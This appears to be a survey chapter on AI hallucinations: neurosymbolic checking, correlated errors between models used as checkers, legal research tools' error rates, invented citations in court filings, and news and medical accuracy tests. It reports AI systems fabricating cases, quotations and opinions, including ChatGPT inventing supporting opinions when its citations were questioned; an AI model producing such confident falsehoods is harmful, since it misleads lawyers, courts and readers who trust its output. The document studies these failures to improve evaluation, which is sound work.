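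Suppose a company's revenue rose from $80 million to $100 million and a chatbot claims growth of 20% because it divided the increase by the later figure. Dividing by the earlier figure gives the correct answer, 25%, so the solver rejects the claim. The solver catches the error because the system sets up the calculation without relying on the chatbot's answer. If the system had reused the chatbot's formula, the solver would have confirmed the mistake. But the solver can't detect when the system itself has retrieved the wrong year's revenue or chosen the wrong calculation. The tests, which include a new set of 600 questions drawn from company filings, all concern financial documents.

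*NeSy-RAG* (2026) combines retrieval with symbolic reasoning to answer questions about written rules. A language model turns each retrieved passage into a small program in the logic language Prolog, with a link to its source, and a Prolog engine derives the answer from these programs. If an employee asks about study leave without giving her length of service, the engine can identify the missing fact so that the system can ask for it. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks also reason from written rules, but they use a policy document that a company chooses in advance, whereas NeSy-RAG also has to find the right rule.

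The system outperformed general language models on ShARC, a set of questions about how rules apply to a person's circumstances. Comparing whole systems doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the logic engine. To measure that, researchers would need to test the same model with retrieval alone, formal reasoning alone, both and neither, much as Jin and colleagues did for search and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, still treats adding symbolic reasoning mainly as a research opportunity.

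### Embodied agents with symbolic planning

A symbolic planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, using explicit rules about what each action does. Its plans are reliable if the rules and the description of the scene are right, but the search can be slow. In *NeSyPr*, Choi, Kim and Woo (2025) therefore used a planner only to train a small language model, which then planned without it.

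The model learns from the planner's solutions to a few example tasks. As it does so, it builds up a table of numerical patterns that it can combine into new plans, a little like a cook who reuses the same techniques in different recipes. When it acts, it also keeps separate records of patterns from successful and failed attempts. For each possible next word, it calculates

log P(word | successful patterns) − log P(word | failed patterns).

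Suppose "take" has a probability of 0.5 with either the successful or the failed patterns, while "open" has 0.4 with the successful patterns and 0.1 with the failed ones. "Take" scores 0 and "open" scores log 4, or about 1.4, so the model favours "open" although "take" looked more likely at first.

The table shows results for a simplified version of the game Minecraft, with 29 training tasks and 389 new test tasks.

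| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Model given similar solved tasks as examples, no training | 16.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.4% |
| NeSyPr without the table of patterns | 47.9% |
| NeSyPr without the comparison of successes and failures | 59.9% |
| Full NeSyPr | 65.2% |

Every version of the model that Choi and colleagues tested on these tasks, including the untrained one, chose actions that were possible at the time in at least 99% of cases. SayCan's estimates of whether an action would succeed would therefore have added little here. The failures came from sequences of possible actions that didn't reach the goal.

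Training replaces the planner's search with a quick approximation. On problems that took the planner more than 10 seconds, NeSyPr completed about half within a 5-second limit. It also worked with incomplete scene descriptions, which made the planner fail. But nothing checks its plans, so they lack the planner's guarantee. If there is enough time, a developer could have the planner check each plan before the robot acts.

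The experiments ran in simulators that supplied the scene as a list of symbols, so they did not test perception. They also measured task completion, so they do not show whether symbolic planning makes a model's answers more factual.

### Why independent errors matter

Suppose a system finds a document, extracts a fact from it and draws a conclusion, and each step is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the system is right

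0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

of the time. Of 1,000 answers, 729 are correct and 271 are wrong.

Adding a checker that catches 80% of the errors and never rejects a correct answer would remove 217 wrong answers and leave 54. The system would then give 783 answers, about 7% of them wrong.

If the checker relies on the same faulty source as the system, it might catch only 20% of the errors. It would then remove 54 wrong answers and leave 217, so about 23% of the 946 accepted answers would be wrong. This checker may have performed as well as the first one when its developers tested it on other kinds of errors.

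A perfect checker that examines only one step can be much less useful than the imperfect checker that covers all three. A solver that catches every faulty conclusion but does not examine the document or the extracted fact accepts 900 of the 1,000 answers, of which 171 (19%) are wrong.

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Two independent checkers that each catch 80% of the errors would together leave 11 wrong answers, or about 1.5% of those accepted. If the second always misses the same errors as the first, 7% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

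Checkers that look for evidence often search the same sources as the system they check. *SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of systems that plan their own searches, notes that such a checker cannot correct a claim if the truth is missing from the documents it can search. Truth-discovery methods estimate the reliability of each source and the truth of each claim together, so agreement between reliable sources counts for more. According to *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), researchers who apply formal methods to fact-checking have not yet adopted truth discovery.

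### How often models make the same mistake

Using a different language model as the checker gives only some independence, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with one correct and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option substantially more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models. Replacing both the writer and the checker with more accurate models could therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for the checker to catch.

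*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It also tested a majority vote among 15 models. If each model were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. The actual vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to tell which one. The weaker models probably also lowered the vote's score, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model.

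The overlap in errors varies between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, counting only cases where at least one of them was wrong. Among four example pairs, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Two independent models that were each wrong 30% of the time and chose evenly among the wrong options would have a share of about 6%. A developer may therefore be able to find a fairly independent checker, but has to measure the overlap on the questions that matter.

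Models also share errors outside multiple-choice questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model forecast the outcomes of 568 events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Unlike a factual question, however, a forecast can have a surprising outcome that makes every forecaster wrong at once.

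All these studies measure whether models make the same mistakes when answering, not whether one model notices another's mistakes when checking. A model that would have given the same wrong answer might still reject it after reading the source. A direct test would give the checker wrong answers and compare how often it catches the ones it would have given itself with how often it catches the rest.

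Solvers and code interpreters are more independent because they don't share a language model's associations or its tendency to miscalculate, but they are independent only in the calculation. If the same model answers the question and translates it for the solver, it can misread the question both times.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

The evidence is broadest for retrieval combined with preference training or reinforcement learning. The experiments cover general factual questions, including questions typed into Google, quiz questions and questions that need several Wikipedia pages to answer. Many of these tests expect a short answer that appears in a public document, and HalluHard's results suggest that performance on them is a poor guide to the accuracy of long answers on specialist subjects.

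The experiments that combine retrieval with formal checking cover company accounts and the application of written rules, where claims already take a form that software can test. The question of why a war began would be much harder to formalise. The tests of NeSyPr, which combines embodied planning with symbolic reasoning, are even narrower and cover only tasks in simulators.

None of the studies described here tests all four approaches together. A complete ablation would need 16 versions of the same system, one for each combination of the four parts, and questions on which every part could make a difference. One such question might be whether a patient can safely take another tablet from the bottle on the table. The system would need a camera to identify the bottle, a search to find the current dosage limit, a solver to compare that limit with the doses already taken, and training to decline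 to answer if the label is unreadable.

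## Combined systems in law, news and medicine

Commercial assistants already combine retrieval with preference training. Outsiders can't remove one part and retest the product, so they can only ask it questions and count its errors. Those error counts measure how reliable the combination was at the time, but not how much each part contributed.

### Legal research products sold as free of hallucinations

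LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated the American market for legal research. In late 2023 both began selling chatbots that retrieve documents from their own databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these products with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't select questions by the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because courts disagree or the law has changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI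 in March and April 2024, but Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research only in late May, because Thomson Reuters had refused three earlier requests for access to it.

Graders with legal expertise marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a key claim. They counted refusals and uncited correct answers as incomplete. Another grader re-marked 48 of the answers and reached the same verdict on 85% of them.

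| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched the hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI only because it left many questions without a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46% of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false claim was enough to fail an answer.

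All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which encourages guessing, and the commercial products may have used different models and instructions.

LexisNexis's promise could be true in a narrow sense, since Lexis+ AI's links generally led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also keep it. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided.

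Many errors were misuses of evidence. Westlaw credited a court with a policy that the defendant had announced, and described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which is impossible on a question of federal law. Several of its other answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided. To catch these errors, a lawyer would have to read enough of the cited case to tell the court's decision from the arguments and earlier rulings it describes.

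Citations help less when the law has changed. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that described the old standard, so a reader who checked the case would have found support for the answer. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without any citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that its software hides links to overruled cases, which would leave readers with no source to check for the claims most likely to be false.

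These figures describe products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives a range of 17% to 33%, from the version of the study that a law journal published in 2025. HalluHard's newer results on legal questions look similar, but they are percentages of claims rather than answers, so they don't show whether legal answers have improved.

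### Invented citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An allegation by the other side is usually not enough.

The list had 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor that checked the page two days later. The list grew by about five cases a day in 2026, at much the same pace before and after May. Because it relies on contributors, that pace partly reflects how quickly people report cases.

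National lists count cases differently. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October, but it includes suspected ones. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Droit-inc, 2026) reports that a Canadian database had 284 decisions by 4 November, 230 of which involved citations of non-existent cases. People representing themselves accounted for 83% of the Canadian decisions examined.

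None of these totals is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The total can rise even while models improve, if more people use them or judges check more carefully. It is also certainly too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many hallucinations probably go unnoticed, that judges don't mention every one they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find.

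Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 such errors. Invented cases accounted for 53%, misrepresentations of real cases for 26%, and false quotations for 20%. The people filing the documents could have caught the invented cases by looking them up and the false quotations by searching the opinions. These two types made up nearly three quarters of the errors, and catching them requires no legal judgment. The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher than 26%, because judges and opposing lawyers are more likely to miss them.

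Most of the people caught had used general chatbots, particularly ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The newspaper adds that Charlotin's data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable, though they still make errors. But those tools could also appear in fewer cases because fewer people use them, or because their users check more.

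Systems that search can also mislead lawyers. In November 2026, two High Court judges in England called a prosecutor's explanation for citing a non-existent case "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

Some lawyers made things worse by using the model to check its own output. When the court questioned the citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that led to the $5,000 fine, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In 2026 a lawyer in Louisiana learned from a clerk that his draft contained made-up quotations. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations.

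### Assistants' answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A typical question was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" Journalists assessed about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and checked whether they added opinion or presented opinion as fact.

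The EBU reports a significant issue in 45% of the answers. It found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. The 45% is not the share of false answers, because an entirely true answer can still fail by crediting the wrong newspaper. When minor problems are included, 81% of answers had at least one problem, ASIS International reports.

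Gemini accounted for much of the overall figure, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The difference came mainly from sourcing, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and under 25% of each other assistant's.

Readers could have caught some of these errors by checking the citations. Popular Information reports that 12% of the direct quotations were inaccurate, and anyone can check a quotation by searching for it in the original article. If an answer cites no source, the reader has to find one first.

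The BBC had run a similar test in early 2025 and found significant issues in 51% of answers. Within a year, the figure fell to 37% in the later study, apparently for the BBC's part alone, since the total for all broadcasters was 45%. The EBU has since looked for ways to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

In a similar 2026 study that was not a replication, the start-up Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about politics, health and foreign affairs to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, and in nearly 52% of Grok's. Forum AI's own model graded the answers, with input from experts on foreign affairs. Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data.

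Forum AI also found that the answers with the most impressive citations were the most likely to contain factual errors, perhaps because they were longer and made more claims. A reader therefore can't judge an answer's accuracy by how well sourced it looks. The assistants cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of answers about foreign policy, and a reader who followed those links might find full support for a false claim.

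Better sources should reduce this problem. In a preprint, researchers from Stanford and other institutions had 15 models rate more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. The models did poorly, but selecting the evidence for them can improve their verdicts, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

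### Answers that change from one day to the next

Most tests ask each question once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the five criteria that its staff used:

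- factuality, which covers accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency between days and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions

Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. The errors often involved facts that had changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots gave £8.86 as a weekly payment to asylum seekers, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. An old web page could support either of these outdated answers, so a reader would have to check the source's date as well as its content.

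Gemini made a different kind of mistake when asked how many migrants had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result, 12,210, still includes the people who arrived on 1 August. A citation to the official statistics would confirm both numbers. To find the error, a reader would need to redo the calculation and notice the dates, or look up the official figure for January to June.

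Some answers changed although the facts had not. When Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct answer, the 2025 women's European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others. An assistant's answers can vary like this because the model picks each token partly at random, a search returns different pages, or the company has updated the model. The answers alone don't show which of these happened.

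This variation also limits what a single test can show. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on 80% of days, with each day independent of the others. A tester who asks once has an 80% chance of recording it as reliable. Asking on two different days gives a 36% chance of at least one wrong answer.

Asking a model the same question again can reveal an uncertain answer, but not an error the model repeats every time. Chris Morris, the head of Full Fact, told reporters that models give correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. He wants companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change.

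### Medical claims and what they leave out

Medical developers also advertise low error rates. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI systems for clinical documentation. According to the AI Incident Database, the state concluded that the company's claims about low error and hallucination rates may have misled hospitals and clinicians. The settlement restricted the company's future claims and required it to disclose more about performance and risk.

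A very low error rate can be accurate but misleading. Suppose a system summarises 10,000 patient records, each summary contains 20 statements, and 100 summaries contain one error each. The error rate is 0.05% of statements but 1% of summaries. At that rate, a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day would have about ten with an error.

Documentation systems summarize a patient's record, so a clinician can check the summary against it. An assistant that answers clinical questions has to find the evidence first. Search greatly reduced unsupported claims on HalluHard's medical questions, but that test checked only whether the cited source supported each claim.

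A clinician would also ask whether the source applies to the patient. If a parent asks about a medicine for a child and the assistant quotes the adult dose from a valid guideline, the citation is accurate but the answer is dangerous. An answer could also give the right dose but omit a warning about kidney disease. Checking each claim against the source would miss that omission, because no sentence in the answer would be false.

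### Why an error rate does not carry over to another field

The rates reported for these systems differ in what they count as well as in the subject:

| Test | Counted unit | Error | Grader | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal products, 2024 | Answer | False statement or unsupported citation | Legal experts | 17–33% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Answer | Major accuracy problem | Journalists | 20% |
| Forum AI on elections, 2026 | Answer | At least one factual error | AI model | Nearly 36% |
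| OpenAI on typical ChatGPT prompts, 2025 | Claim | Factual error | AI model | 4.5% |

OpenAI's error rate of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking with browsing is much lower than the EBU's 20%, but it is a share of claims, not responses. It therefore doesn't mean that 95% of answers are free of errors. The model made 7.2 correct claims per response, which implies about 0.34 wrong claims per response. If no response contained more than one wrong claim, 34% of responses would contain an error. If the wrong claims came in groups of three, about 11% would. The EBU's figure lies between these values, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, although the EBU's journalists counted only major problems and used different questions.

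A system's measured error rate also depends on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose a legal assistant is wrong on 10% of questions about simple facts and 40% of questions about recent changes in the law. A test with four simple questions for every hard one gives an error rate of 16%. With the proportions reversed, the same assistant has an error rate of 34%. Tests on news have a related problem, because the answer to a question may change while the test is running.

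The available sources also differ between fields. Lexis+ AI could draw on a large collection of court decisions, while Ask Practical Law AI had only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, which helps explain its many incomplete answers. A news assistant may have to rely on the first reports of an event, some of which are wrong. Even a perfect model would make more errors with some of these sources than with others.

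A law firm or hospital that wants to know how often a product will get its questions wrong therefore has to test the product on those questions and have specialists grade the answers. The test also has to be large enough, because a product that is wrong 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly.
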